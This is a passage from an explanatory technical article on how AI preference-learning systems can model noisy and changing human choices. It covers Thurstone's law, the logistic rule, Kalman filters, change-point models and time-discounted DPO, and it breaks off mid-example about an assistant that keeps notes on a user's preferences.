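The same problem affects a dispute about life satisfaction. *Your life satisfaction will change more than you think* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2020) reanalysed a long-running American survey and found that people predicted too little change. In reply, *Life satisfaction and the 'end of history illusion'* (Busseri and Harris, 2020) reported that only 36% of individuals predicted too little change, while 38% were accurate and 26% predicted too much. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average change was 0.97 points and the average predicted change was 0.82. If actual and predicted changes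 both follow a bell curve, noise of about half a point in each rating would be enough to create that difference.

### How often to ask again

The Dutch estimates suggest how long an answer stays useful. If the variance of people's lasting values is 1, a reliability of 0.55 implies a noise variance of about 0.8 in one answer. If stability declines steadily to 0.80 over twelve years, the average squared change in a person's value after *t* years is 2(1 − 0.80^(*t*/12)). This takes about 28 years to reach 0.8, so for decades noise adds more error to a single answer than drift does. Averaging ten answers from well-separated days reduces the noise variance to about 0.08, which drift exceeds after a little over two years.

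For basic values, a system would therefore learn more from asking several times over the next few months than from asking once a year. It should ask again sooner if someone is a young adult or has recently had a child, moved country or been through another major change. The table gives retest figures for each domain. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite the first two figures. The second comes from studies of migration and other life changes, so it may understate how stable most people's values are.

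| What people were asked about | Interval | Stability | Corrected for noise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic values | Six weeks | Correlation of 0.75 | No |
| Basic values, during life changes | One to two years | Correlation of 0.56 | No |
| Basic values, Dutch adults | Twelve years | Correlation of 0.44 | No; about 0.8 after a rough correction |
| Appetite for risk | Six months | High for a general factor, lower for tasks | Partly, by pooling many measures |
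| Hard choices between kidney patients | Up to two weeks | About 80% of pairs of answers match | No |
| Legal abortion after rape | Two years | 89% give the same answer | No |
| End-of-life care | Varies by study | Over 70% of preferences unchanged in 17 of 24 studies | No |

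## How do probabilistic models represent a noisy chooser?

A system can average numerical ratings, but many systems learn from choices, and a single choice shows only which option a person picked. To infer values from choices, a system needs a model of how noise affects what people pick. Louis Thurstone proposed one in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), and later models still resemble it.

### Values that fluctuate

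Thurstone started from the fact that a person who repeatedly compares the same two handwriting samples doesn't always prefer the same one. He inferred that the quality she sees in each sample varies between occasions around a typical value, and that she prefers whichever seems better at that moment.

Suppose sample A is typically 1 point better than sample B, and the perceived quality of each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the two vary independently, the difference in perceived quality has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, points. The chooser prefers A whenever A's perceived quality is higher than B's, which happens about 76% of the time.

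The full law allows each option to have its own spread, σA or σB, and allows the two fluctuations to have a correlation *r*:

P(A) = Φ((*u*A − *u*B)/√(σA² + σB² − 2*r*σAσB)).

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a bell curve that lies below *x* standard deviations. Thurstone gave the example of a judge in a generous mood, who sees more merit than usual in both samples. That makes the correlation *r* positive, and the shared increase cancels out when the judge compares the samples. If *r* were 0.9 in the example above, the chooser would prefer A 99% of the time instead of 76%. The correlation can also be negative, if one unusually fine sample makes the other look worse. Thurstone thought it safe to treat *r* as zero for things as complex as handwriting, and his simpler versions of the law leave it out.

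His companion paper, *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, shows that the frequency of a choice doesn't measure the gap in value by itself. It describes three samples, A, B and C. Perceived quality varies 1.5 times as much for B as for A, and 1.5 times as much for C as for B. People prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B equally often, yet the gap in value between C and B is 1.5 times the gap between B and A. The larger gap comes with more noise, so it produces the same frequency.

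Thurstone was less sure that his law of comparative judgment applied to groups than to individuals, because a group might be split by prejudices for or against some feature. If seven of ten raters always prefer A and three always prefer B, their pooled choices look like those of one person who wavers and picks A 70% of the time.

### The logistic rule

Thurstone's law is an early random utility model. In this family of models, each option has a utility *u* plus a random term ε, and the person picks the option with the highest total. The models differ in how the random terms are distributed. Thurstone used bell curves. The most common choice today is the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer upper tail, which statisticians also use for extremes such as a river's highest flood of the year. The chance that a Gumbel term falls below *z* is

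exp(−exp(−β*z*)).

A larger β means less noise, since the standard deviation is about 1.28/β.

To find how often A wins, we can turn each option's total into a waiting time, *T* = exp(−β(*u* + ε)), so that the higher total has the shorter wait. *T* is longer than some time *t* when ε is below −ln(*t*)/β − *u*. Putting this into the Gumbel formula gives a chance of

exp(−*t* × exp(β*u*)).

This describes an alarm that is equally likely to go off at every moment, at a rate of exp(β*u*). When two such alarms are running, the chance that A's goes off first is its share of the combined rate:

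P(A) = exp(β*u*A)/(exp(β*u*A) + exp(β*u*B)).

Each additional option adds a term to the denominator. With two options, this is the same logistic rule that the diffusion model of accumulating evidence produces, so a good fit doesn't show which process generated the choices.

Gumbel noise, which produces the logistic rule, and bell-shaped noise give similar results unless one option is much better. Suppose both models give A a 70% chance of being chosen over B. If the difference in value between A and B triples, that chance rises to 93% with Gumbel noise and 94% with bell-shaped noise. If the difference grows to five times its original size, the chance of mistakenly choosing B is 1.4% with Gumbel noise but only 0.4% with bell-shaped noise.

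The rule has several names because it came from several fields. In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each option a strength *w* and set the chance that A beats B at *w*A/(*w*A + *w*B), which is the logistic rule if *w* = exp(β*u*). In 1959 Duncan Luce derived the same form from an axiom that implies the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. In the 1970s Robin Plackett extended it to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices from the options that remain. In the same decade Daniel McFadden made it a standard tool for predicting choices such as how commuters travel. AI researchers often call it Boltzmann rationality, after a similar formula in physics.

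### Two justifications for the formula

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, justify the rule by assuming as little as possible about people's mistakes. Suppose three options are worth 2, 1 and 0 to Omar, and we know only that he gets 1.5 on average. Many patterns of choice give that average, such as picking the first two options half the time each, or the first 75% of the time and the worst 25%. Jeon and colleagues choose the pattern with the highest entropy, which spreads his choices as evenly as the average allows. The result is always the logistic rule. Here β is 0.83, and Omar picks the three options 61.6%, 26.8% and 11.6% of the time.

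A second justification, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace to work inspired by thermodynamics, assumes that finding the best option takes effort. The person weighs the benefit of a better choice against the effort of departing from what she would do without thinking. If that effort has a particular mathematical form, her odds of choosing A over B equal her default odds multiplied by exp(β(*u*A − *u*B)). The formula given earlier for how training changes a chatbot's responses has the same form, with 1/λ in place of β.

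Neither derivation is evidence about how people behave. The first shows what a modeller should assume if she knows only how far a person falls short on average, but people's mistakes often have a pattern. It also doesn't imply that a person has one fixed β. Suppose Omar falls short by 0.3 on average, whether two options differ in value by 1 or by 10. He then picks the worse option 30% of the time when the difference is 1, which gives a β of 0.85, and 3% of the time when it is 10, which gives a β of 0.35.

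### Seven choices out of ten

Nadia chooses between the same two jobs ten times, picking A seven times and B three times. Under the logistic rule, the odds of A over B are exp(β(*u*A − *u*B)), so the estimate that fits her choices best is

β(*u*A − *u*B) = ln(7/3) = 0.85.

Her choices determine only this product, so a gap of 1 with a β of 0.85 fits them exactly as well as a gap of 10 with a β of 0.085. Even the sign of the gap is uncertain, because she would make the same choices if she valued B more and had a negative β, meaning that she tended to pick the option she liked less. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simpler models doesn't rule out this kind of explanation, so modellers have to assume that people generally choose what they want.

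Researchers often set β to 1 and measure utility in units of noise. This works for one person's choices but not for comparing people. If Omar picks A nine times out of ten and Nadia picks it less often, he may want it more than she does, or he may just choose more carefully.

The rule makes some predictions that don't depend on the value of β, provided β is the same for every pair of options. If Nadia picks A over B 70% of the time and B over a third job, C, 90% of the time, her odds of picking A over C are 7/3 × 9 = 21, so she should pick A about 95% of the time. If she often picks C instead, the model can't fit her choices with any single value of β.

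Ten choices are also a small sample. Someone who picks A anywhere from 35% to 93% of the time could plausibly produce seven out of ten, so Nadia might even prefer B. How confident a system becomes depends on the β it assumes. Take two hypotheses, that A is better by 1 and that B is better by 1. Each choice of A is exp(β) times as likely under the first as under the second, and each choice of B counts equally strongly the other way. The three choices of B cancel three of the choices of A, which leaves four, so the overall ratio is

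exp(β)⁷/exp(β)³ = exp(4β).

At β = 1, her choices favour the first hypothesis by about 55 to 1, and at β = 3 by about 163,000 to 1. Yet someone with a β of 3 who valued A more by 1 would pick B three or more times out of ten only about 1% of the time. So at β = 3 both hypotheses explain her choices badly, though the second is far worse, and a system that considers only these two won't detect the poor fit.

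### Why some noise helps

If Nadia never made a mistake, she would always pick the better job, whether it was slightly better or much better. Jeon and colleagues point out that when β is very large, a choice shows only that the chosen option is worth at least as much as the others. If she sometimes makes mistakes, how often she does so shows how much more it is worth. If she picks A over B 95% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, the gap in value between A and B is about seven times the gap between A and C (the log odds are ln 19 and ln 1.5).

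Too much noise destroys this information, since at β = 0 she chooses at random whatever the options are. If β is known, each answer gives the most information about the size of a gap when she picks the better option about 92% of the time. Measuring the gap equally precisely would take about ten times as many answers if she picked the better option 60% of the time, and nearly as many if she picked it 99.9% of the time, because reversals would be so rare.

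These models depend on people reversing their choices more often when the options are closer in value. The kidney studies support this assumption better than Agranov and Ortoleva's experiments with gambles do. People who deliberately switch between options as a hedge will distort the model's estimates.

### Three places to put the randomness

The logistic rule assumes that a person has fixed values but makes random errors when comparing how much the options are worth. Another possibility is that a person's preferences vary. Omar might be bolder on some occasions than others, and correctly choose what he prefers each time. A third is that a person knows what she wants but occasionally slips, for example by pressing the wrong button.

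These models can make similar predictions about close decisions but different ones when one option is plainly worse. The table shows how often each model predicts Omar will pick the worse option in three choices. In the first, he slightly prefers a safe gamble to a risky one. In the second, he strongly prefers the safe one. In the third, the two gambles have identical odds, but one pays slightly less. The gaps between the options are 1, 5 and 1, respectively. Comparison noise has a β of 1, slips occur 5% of the time, and the variation in Omar's boldness is set to match the 27% in the first column.

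| Source of randomness | Slightly worse trade-off | Much worse trade-off | Same odds, smaller prizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 27% | 0.7% | 27% |
| Preferences | 27% | Low | 0% |
| Slips | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Everyone prefers more money, however bold or cautious they feel, so varying preferences would never lead Omar to pick the smaller prizes. Comparison noise depends only on the size of the gap, so it would produce the same error rate in the first and third columns.

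In *Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice*, Loomes and Sugden (1998) tested the three models by giving people the same decisions twice. The model with only slips generally fit poorly. Comparison noise predicted that people would choose plainly worse gambles more often than they did, while varying preferences couldn't explain why they ever chose them. Combining models seems to work better. In *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) analysed the choices of two groups of 46 people, who each faced 90 pairs of gambles. The best model combined varying preferences with occasional slips, which became rarer as people gained experience. This also fits the low rates of inconsistency that Sanborn and colleagues report for pairs with a plainly better gamble.

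Thurstone's law offers another explanation. Two gambles with identical odds are very similar, so whatever makes one look better at a given moment probably does the same for the other. Their fluctuations are then highly correlated, so people make few errors even when the gap is small. The usual models of comparison noise fail this test mainly because they assume that the noise affects each option independently.

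How a system should treat a reversal depends on what caused it. A slip gives it almost no information about what Omar wants. A misjudgment suggests that the options are close in value to him. If his boldness varies, the reversal reflected a real preference at the time, and no single utility for the risky gamble will describe him.

Many practical models combine two sources of randomness, as Christiano and colleagues did by adding occasional coin-flip answers to the logistic rule. Without such an allowance, rare accidents can distort the estimates. If β is 1 and Nadia values one response 10 points above another, under the logistic rule she would pick the worse one about once in 22,000 choices. If she presses the wrong button once in a hundred choices, the best-fitting gap falls from 10 to ln 99, or about 4.6.

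### The red bus and the blue bus

Luce's axiom can give implausible predictions when some options are near copies of each other. In the standard example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. If she doesn't care about colour, she should still drive half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time. But under the logistic rule, adding an option can't change the odds between driving and the blue bus. Those odds stay even and the two buses are equally likely, so the predicted share of driving falls from a half to a third.

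The rule fails here because it gives every option its own independent random term, but whatever makes the commuter dislike the blue bus one day, such as rain at the bus stop, will also make her dislike the red one. Thurstone's correlation *r* can represent this shared effect. So can a model in which her preferences vary, where she feels like driving on half of all days and chooses a bus at random on the rest.

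The mistake also affects what a system learns. Fitting the logistic rule to her actual shares of 50%, 25% and 25% gives a value of ln 2, or 0.69, for β times the gap between driving and either bus, although she values all three equally. The same error could occur if a chatbot offered Nadia three responses and two of them were paraphrases of each other. Showing two responses at a time avoids the problem of a third option, but similarity can still make a pair easier to judge than the rule predicts.

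### When more caution looks like less

Using the rule to estimate an attitude, such as how much a person dislikes risk, creates a different problem. *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2018) showed that the standard models can predict that a more cautious person will choose a risky gamble more often than a less cautious one.

Their example, which also appears in a working paper by Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), is a choice between $5 for certain and a gamble that pays $60 with a probability of 10% and $1 otherwise. They use a common formula in which an amount *m* has a utility of *m*¹⁻ω/(1 − ω), or ln *m* when ω is 1, and a higher ω means more dislike of risk. With β set to 1, the logistic rule gives these results:

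| Dislike of risk (ω) | Utility of gamble minus utility of $5 | Chance of choosing the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 87% |
| 0.19 | About 0 | About 50% |
| 0.75 | −1.27 | 22% |
| 2 | −0.70 | 33% |
| 5 | −0.22 | 44% |

Anyone with an ω above 0.19 prefers the $5, and the preference should strengthen as ω rises. But raising ω also changes the units of utility. Above about 0.75, further increases shrink the utility gap between the options while the noise stays the same size, so the model predicts that the most cautious people choose almost at random. Under this model, a person who takes the gamble 33% of the time could have an ω of about 0.32 or about 2.

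Apesteguia and Ballester proved that this happens for every pair of gambles where one is riskier and neither is plainly better, under this formula and another common one. Putting the randomness in ω avoids the problem. If a person's ω varies around her usual level and she takes the gamble whenever ω falls below 0.19, then the higher her usual level, the less often she gambles.

To see how much this matters in practice, they analysed 7,928 choices by 253 Danish adults. The average estimate of ω was 0.66 under the standard model and 0.75 under the model with varying preferences, and both models allowed for slips. For the most cautious fifth of participants, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87 respectively. The participants' true attitudes are unknown, but the theory predicts that the standard model will give lower estimates and that the gap will be wider among cautious people. The same flaw can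 affect estimates of patience, though it made almost no difference to them in the Danish data.

Researchers still use random utility models despite this result, and *Rehabilitating the Random Utility Model* is one response to it. Changing the units can sometimes help. In the example above, the problem disappears if the model measures the gap in dollars, by comparing $5 with the certain amount the person would find as good as the gamble. That amount always falls as ω rises. Nathaniel Wilcox's earlier proposal, contextual utility, rescales the gap for each choice. Apesteguia and Ballester found that it worked for the gambles he considered but not for gambles with more than three possible outcomes.

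### Corrections, demonstrations and off switches

People tell machines what they want in many ways besides picking from a menu. Jeon and colleagues extend the logistic rule to these cases by treating each action as a choice from the things the person could have done. The system first lists those alternatives, which often exist only implicitly. It then translates each into robot behaviour, a step they call grounding, because a reward function can score a route through a room but can't score a sentence or a shove. The chance of each action is

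P(action) = exp(β × average reward of the resulting behaviour)/(sum of the same term for every alternative).

| Feedback | What the person could have done | What the system compares |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Picked either of two behaviours | The two behaviours |
| Demonstration | Shown any possible route | All possible routes |
| Correction | Pushed the robot's arm in any direction | The smoothly altered route that each push would produce |
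| Off switch | Pressed it or done nothing | Stopping where it is and carrying on |
| Instruction | Said any of the sentences it understands | The average route that fits each sentence |
| Praise or punishment | Given either | What the robot did and what she expected it to do |

For example, Nadia's robot is about to cross a rug. Letting it continue is worth −3 to her if she minds and 1 if she doesn't. Stopping it is worth 0 either way. With β = 1, she presses the off switch 95% of the time if she minds and 27% of the time if she doesn't. A press therefore raises the odds that she minds by a factor of about 3.5.

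If she does nothing, the system should favor, by a factor of about 15, the conclusion that she doesn't mind. That is reasonable if she is watching the robot. If she is in another room, she made no choice, so the system has no evidence for its stronger conclusion. Jeon and colleagues warn that implicit alternatives carry this risk, because the system can be wrong about what the person was choosing between.

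Considering what else a person could have said also helps a robot interpret instructions sensibly. If Nadia says "Do not go into the water", the robot could obey her by standing still. But she could have said "Stand still" if she had wanted that, so the robot treats her choice of the other sentence as evidence that she wants it to move.

A demonstration can reveal more than a comparison, because the person implicitly rejects every other route. Jeon and colleagues tested this in simulated grids of 25 by 25 squares, where the reward depended on three colour values. Demonstrations were more useful at first, and comparisons were better later for refining the estimate of the reward. But the simulated people never made mistakes, so the best order might differ for real people.

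The problem of the red and blue buses also arises with demonstrations, because many routes are nearly identical. Suppose a robot's list contains 90 slightly different routes to the left of a table and 10 to the right, all equally good. The rule gives Nadia a 90% chance of going left. If she has no preference between the sides and goes left only half the time, the system will wrongly infer that she prefers the right.

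Jeon and colleagues combine several kinds of feedback by multiplying their probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. They also suggest learning from which kind of feedback a person chooses to give. If Nadia turns the robot off when she could have nudged it, stopping was probably better than anything a nudge would have achieved. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that, given her values, the noise in one action is independent of the noise in the others. A passing mood breaks this assumption. If she is irritable one afternoon, she may push the robot away, punish it and then switch it off, and the system will count one bad mood as three separate pieces of evidence about what she wants.

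## How can a model follow values that change?

The choice models described so far give each option a fixed value. A state-space model instead treats Nadia's value as a hidden quantity that can move between answers. In its simplest form,

value today = value yesterday + a small random change

answer today = value today + noise.

The changes add up, because each day's value starts from the previous day's. The noise affects one answer and then disappears.

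### One cycle of the Kalman filter

The usual way to track a changing value is the Kalman filter, which keeps a running estimate and a variance that measures the estimate's uncertainty. Piray and Daw (2021) use it as the starting point for a theory of how people and animals learn from rewards, in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility*. The same arithmetic works for survey answers.

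Suppose a system estimates the importance of income to Nadia at 70 out of 100, with a variance of 20, so the estimate is typically off by about 4.5 points. Her value may change before her next answer, which adds 5 to the variance. The noise in each answer has a variance of 100, or a typical size of 10 points.

The system begins by predicting her next answer. Her value is as likely to have risen as fallen, so the prediction stays at 70, but its variance grows to 20 + 5 = 25. She then answers 50. The system moves its estimate part of the way towards her answer, with a weight of

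25/(25 + 100) = 0.2.

The new estimate is 70 − 0.2 × 20 = 66, and its variance shrinks to (1 − 0.2) × 25 = 20. In general, with every term a variance,

weight = (old uncertainty + change)/(old uncertainty + change + noise).

The model gives a new answer more weight when values change more, because the old estimate is more likely to be out of date, and less weight when answers are noisier, because the new answer is less informative.

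The variance in this example ends where it began, so the next answer will also get a weight of 0.2. The filter always settles into a balance like this if the amounts of change and noise stay the same. Only the ratios between the variances matter, as *Uncertainty-driven regulation of learning and exploration in adolescents* points out, so we can set the noise variance to 1. Let *q* be the change variance and *g* the settled weight. The uncertainty is then *g* after each answer and *g* + *q* before the next one, so *g* = (*g* + *q*)/(*g* + *q* + 1), which simplifies to

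*g*² = *q*(1 − *g*).

Each new answer gets a weight of about 0.10 if *q* is 0.01 and about 0.39 if *q* is 0.25. If her value never changes, the weight keeps shrinking. In that case, a system that starts with no information about her value gives the first answer full weight, the second a weight of 1/2, and the *n*th a weight of 1/*n*, so its estimate is the plain average of all her answers.

As a rough guide for basic values, the earlier estimates from the Dutch panel imply a noise variance of about 0.8 and a change variance of about 0.037 per year, a ratio of 0.046. If Nadia answers once a year, each answer should get a weight of about 0.19. If she answers monthly, her values have less time to change between answers, so the weight falls to about 0.06. If she answers yearly and then leaves a five-year gap, her next answer should get a weight of about 0.30.

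### Lagging behind or following noise

A low weight gives the system a long memory, so it is slow to notice a real change. A high weight makes it quick to notice changes but also quick to follow noise. The table compares two weights with a plain average, again with noise of 10 points per answer:

| Weight on each new answer | Answers needed to close 90% of the gap after a lasting jump | Typical error from noise while her value is steady |
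|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 5 | 4.9 points |
| 0.10 | 22 | 2.3 points |
| Plain average, with 50 answers before the jump | 450 | 1.4 points |

Choosing the right weight requires knowing how much of the variation comes from change rather than noise. Piray and Daw point out that both make outcomes harder to predict, so a learner can easily confuse them. But change makes neighbouring outcomes more alike, while noise makes them less alike, so both can be estimated from a long enough series. Their model estimates them together and recovered the correct amounts in simulations.

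A learner that underestimates noise will overestimate change to compensate. Piray and Daw suggest this happens in anxiety. A preference-learning system could make a similar mistake. If it assumed a noise variance of 25 for Nadia when the true variance was 100, it would give each of her answers a weight of 0.36 instead of 0.2.

### Tracking values through choices

The logistic rule can also allow for change, if each option's utility depends on the date:

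P(A at time *t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−β(*u*A(*t*) − *u*B(*t*)))).

*A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces the first use of the dynamic Bradley-Terry model to a 1994 analysis of sports results by Fahrmeir and Tutz. The model can also describe consumers comparing products.

A simple way to follow the scores is to make a small correction after each match, which is how *Pairwise Comparisons with Flexible Time-Dynamics* (2019) describes the World Chess Federation's method. The correction is larger when the result is more surprising. Suppose a system with β set to 1 estimates the gap between Nadia's two jobs at 0.85, which gives her a 70% chance of choosing A. If the system moves the gap by 0.2 times the surprise, a choice of A raises the gap by 0.2 × 0.3, to 0.91, and a choice of B lowers it by 0.2 × 0.7, to 0.71.

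Choices take longer to reveal a change than ratings do. A choice that could go either way carries as much information about the gap as a rating with a noise variance of 4, and a choice that goes one way 90% of the time carries as much as a rating with a noise variance of about 11. With a change variance of 0.01, raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 cuts the settled weight from about 0.10 to 0.05.

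A static model ignores the dates of choices, and it doesn't always return the average over time. Suppose Nadia's gap is 4 for the first half of her choices and 0 for the second. She picks A 98% of the time in the first half and 50% in the second, or 74% overall. The static model converts 74% into a gap of about 1.05, although her average gap was 2. *Time-evolving psychological processes over repeated decisions* (2019) found a mismatch of this kind in data from three well-known experiments. Models whose parameters changed during the task fit better than a static one, and the changes differed between people, sometimes in direction.

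The best-developed tests of such models come from simple perceptual tasks, many of them with animals. Roy, Bak and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, studied mice that saw a striped pattern on the left or right of a screen and turned a wheel to report the side. Their program, PsyTrack, models the mouse's choice with a logistic rule that puts weights on the pattern's strength on each side and on any habitual preference for one side. Each weight can change a little after every trial, at its own rate.

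PsyTrack estimates several weights per trial from one choice per trial, which is possible only because it assumes that each weight stays close to its previous value. It first finds the rates of change that make the whole series of choices most probable, then estimates the weights. With 5,000 simulated choices, it recovered both the weights and their rates of change. In data from one mouse, the weights on the left and right patterns first separated in the tenth training session, which was also the first in which the mouse did better than chance.

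A separate rate for each weight would be useful for human values too. Nadia's view of income may change over a few years while her view of honesty barely changes, and a single rate would be wrong for at least one. But few preference datasets contain thousands of choices from one person. Even the participants who completed the largest kidney study answered only about 300 questions.

### Sudden changes

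PsyTrack assumes gradual change, so it turns a sudden jump into a smooth slope. A change-point model handles jumps better because it assumes that a value usually stays the same but has a small chance of jumping before each answer.

Suppose Nadia's value has been steady at 70, with noise of 10 points, and there is a 2% chance that it will jump, typically by 20 points, before her next answer. She answers 40. Noise alone would rarely produce an answer that low, so the probability of a jump rises from 2% to about 25%. If her next answer is 42, the probability rises to about 92%, and the model's estimate of her value, assuming a jump, is in the mid-40s. A Kalman filter with a fixed weight of 0.10 would still estimate her value at about 64.5.

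If a person can return to an earlier way of choosing, a hidden Markov model is more suitable. It assumes that she is always in one of a few modes, each with its own choice rule, and has a fixed chance of switching modes after each choice. Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, fitted this kind of model to the choices of 37 mice that had already learned the wheel task. Three modes described the choices well. In one, the mouse relied heavily on the pattern, in another it mostly favoured the left, and in the third it mostly favoured the right.

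The median mouse stayed in the biased modes for 12 or 13 trials at a time and in the engaged mode for about 24, which corresponds to a 96% chance of staying engaged after each trial. Mice switched modes in 83% of sessions, although the team analysed only the first 90 trials of each. One mouse was right 90% of the time when engaged and about 60% of the time otherwise. Its mistakes came in runs, whereas many models, including the one that Christiano and colleagues used for blunders, assume that a person is equally likely to make a mistake on every question. If annotators' mistakes also come in runs, a system could give less weight to answers from the bad stretches and more to the rest.

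Ashwood and colleagues also checked whether the model was just dividing a gradual change into separate modes. The model with three modes predicted new choices better than PsyTrack did for all 37 mice. On simulated data with gradual change, the two models did about equally well, so the three-mode model's advantage on real mice is good evidence of switching. Response times, which the model had not used, also differed between the engaged and biased modes.

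People also switched between modes. In a task where they compared the motion of two sets of dots, a model with two or three modes did better than the usual model of random lapses for 24 of 27 people, who switched a median of six times per session. But these tasks have correct answers, and the participants kept returning to earlier modes, so the results are better evidence about transient states than about lasting changes of value. Lasting changes may still be gradual, as learning seems to have been for many of the mice in training.

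### Separating mood from lasting values

The change-point model would make a mistake if Nadia gave her answers of 40 and 42 on the same bad afternoon. Her mood would have lowered both, but the model would treat the second answer as independent evidence of a jump. A system can avoid this by tracking two hidden quantities that change at different speeds:

value(*t*) = value(*t* − 1) + a small random change

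mood(*t*) = φ × mood(*t* − 1) + a random change

answer(*t*) = value(*t*) + mood(*t*) + noise.

The number φ is between 0 and 1, so the mood fades while the value persists. The Kalman filter estimates both at once. When an answer differs from the prediction, the filter divides the error between the mood and the value according to how uncertain each estimate was.

Suppose the system predicts that Nadia will answer 70. The prediction's variance is 10 for her lasting value, 30 for her mood and 60 for noise, and the errors in the three parts are unrelated. She answers 50. The system attributes 10% of the 20-point gap to her value, 30% to her mood and 60% to noise, so its estimate of her value falls by 2 points, to 68, and its estimate of her mood falls by 6. If her mood halves each day, the system will predict an answer of 65 tomorrow and 68 next week. If she keeps answering 50 for several weeks,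 it will lower its estimate of her value further, because a mood would have faded by then.

Separating the parts requires dated answers at several different intervals. Let σe² be the noise variance, σs² the variance of her mood, and *q* the change in her value per day. The average squared difference between two answers *k* days apart is

2σe² + 2σs²(1 − φᵏ) + *kq*.

The table uses a noise variance of 100, a mood variance of 25 that halves its influence each day, and a *q* of 0.1:

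| Time between answers | From noise | From mood | From lasting change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sitting | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| One day | 200 | 25 | 0.1 | 225 |
| One week | 200 | 50 | 0.7 | 250 |
| One year | 200 | 50 | 37 | 287 |
| Five years | 200 | 50 | 183 | 433 |

(Mood's influence here is its correlation from one day to the next, which is φ = 0.5.)

With yearly surveys alone, a researcher could estimate the lasting change from the difference between the last two rows, but she couldn't tell how much of the remaining 250 points was noise and how much was mood. If she collected answers for only a week, she could separate noise from mood but would see almost no lasting change. To measure all three, she needs to repeat questions within a sitting, hold sittings on different days, and collect at least some answers years apart.

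Roy and colleagues also allowed for two speeds, but they did so by giving each weight one rate of change within a session and another between sessions. They separated the two because an animal may forget or consolidate what it has learned before the next session. In a simulation with sessions of 500 trials, their model, PsyTrack, correctly identified which weights changed within sessions, which jumped between them and which did both. But the jumps don't fade, so the model would also need a term that returns to zero to distinguish a passing mood from a lasting change between sessions.

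### Giving old comparisons less weight

AI developers have begun to use simpler versions of these models. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2024) adapts direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on people's comparisons without first building a separate reward model. The adapted version multiplies a comparison's influence by a number γ, slightly below 1, for each time step that passes. With γ at 0.95, a comparison loses half its influence in about 14 steps.

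The person in the earlier example chose A over B fifty times, changed her mind, and then chose B fifty times. Ordinary training would treat her as indifferent. If she made one choice per step and γ is 0.95, her later choices carry 13 times as much total weight as her earlier ones, so the model would put the odds at 13 to 1 in favour of B. For ratings, this discounting matches a settled Kalman filter that gives each new rating a weight of 1 − γ. A γ of 0.90 therefore suits a change variance of about 0.01.

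Son and colleagues proved an upper limit on the new method's expected shortfall for a simple class of models. The limit falls with the fourth root of the number of comparisons, while the limit for standard methods for fixed preferences falls with the square root. Halving it therefore takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. The proof also assumes that the developer knows an upper limit on the total change in preferences and uses it to choose γ.

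All the change in the experiments was simulated. In one experiment, the training data moved gradually from Americans' answers about global issues to answers from people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. The new method predicted the final preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for ordinary DPO. Adding the date to each prompt made little difference. In another experiment, one automatic scoring model labelled the early comparisons and a different one labelled the later ones. The new method's advantage reached 20 percentage points when most labels had changed and the change was recent. The advantage was small when 70% or fewer of the labels had changed, and the method performed no worse when none had changed.

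These results show that discounting works when preferences change in the way the experimenters arranged, but real annotators may change less, or on only a few subjects. In one set of tests, the team set γ using the date of the change, which a developer usually wouldn't know. A single γ also discounts old comparisons at the same rate on every subject, including those on which people's views haven't changed. A very low γ would make the chatbot follow the mood of the latest raters. The method also treats the changes as given, although a chatbot may cause some of them.

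### Standards that shift during training

A person's ratings can also change within minutes because she expects more as an AI agent improves. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used feedback from 50 people who had each watched an agent learn three games, including a search for treasure, and had continuously adjusted a rating for 5 or 10 minutes per game. Early on, a person might give a clumsy search 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1, because the agent is at least exploring. Eight minutes later, she might give a much better search only 0.2. A model trained to predict her ratings would learn to score the clumsy search higher.

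Ji and Chen compare ratings only within 5-second windows. Each window contains 10 short clips, which make 45 pairs. The clip with the higher rating in each pair is treated as preferred, but if the two ratings differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. A rise in the person's standards lowers both ratings in a pair by about the same amount, so the difference between them stays about the same.

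The method worked better than predicting the ratings directly in all three games when the feedback came from the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure game. A version that combined everyone's reward models by voting did best overall, and in the two harder games it also beat a reward that experts had designed.

This feedback comes from real people, but the evidence that their standards shifted is indirect. Ji and Chen show that people gave very different ratings to near-identical clips from different times, which noise could also explain. A more informative test would be whether ratings of similar clips differ more when the clips are further apart in time. Ji and Chen's better evidence is that agents performed worse without the short windows. Noise alone wouldn't cause this, though a slow change in mood could.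 Even if standards did shift, that would not be preference drift, since a stricter evaluator still wants the agent to find the treasure.

### Learning from corrections

An assistant can also find out about a change when its user corrects it. Liang, Kruk and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback*, studied an assistant that keeps written notes on each user. It asks before acting if it is unsure, and updates its notes if the user objects afterwards. Suppose it has noted that Omar likes Coke, but he now prefers Sprite. The assistant sees nothing unclear, so it brings him Coke without asking.

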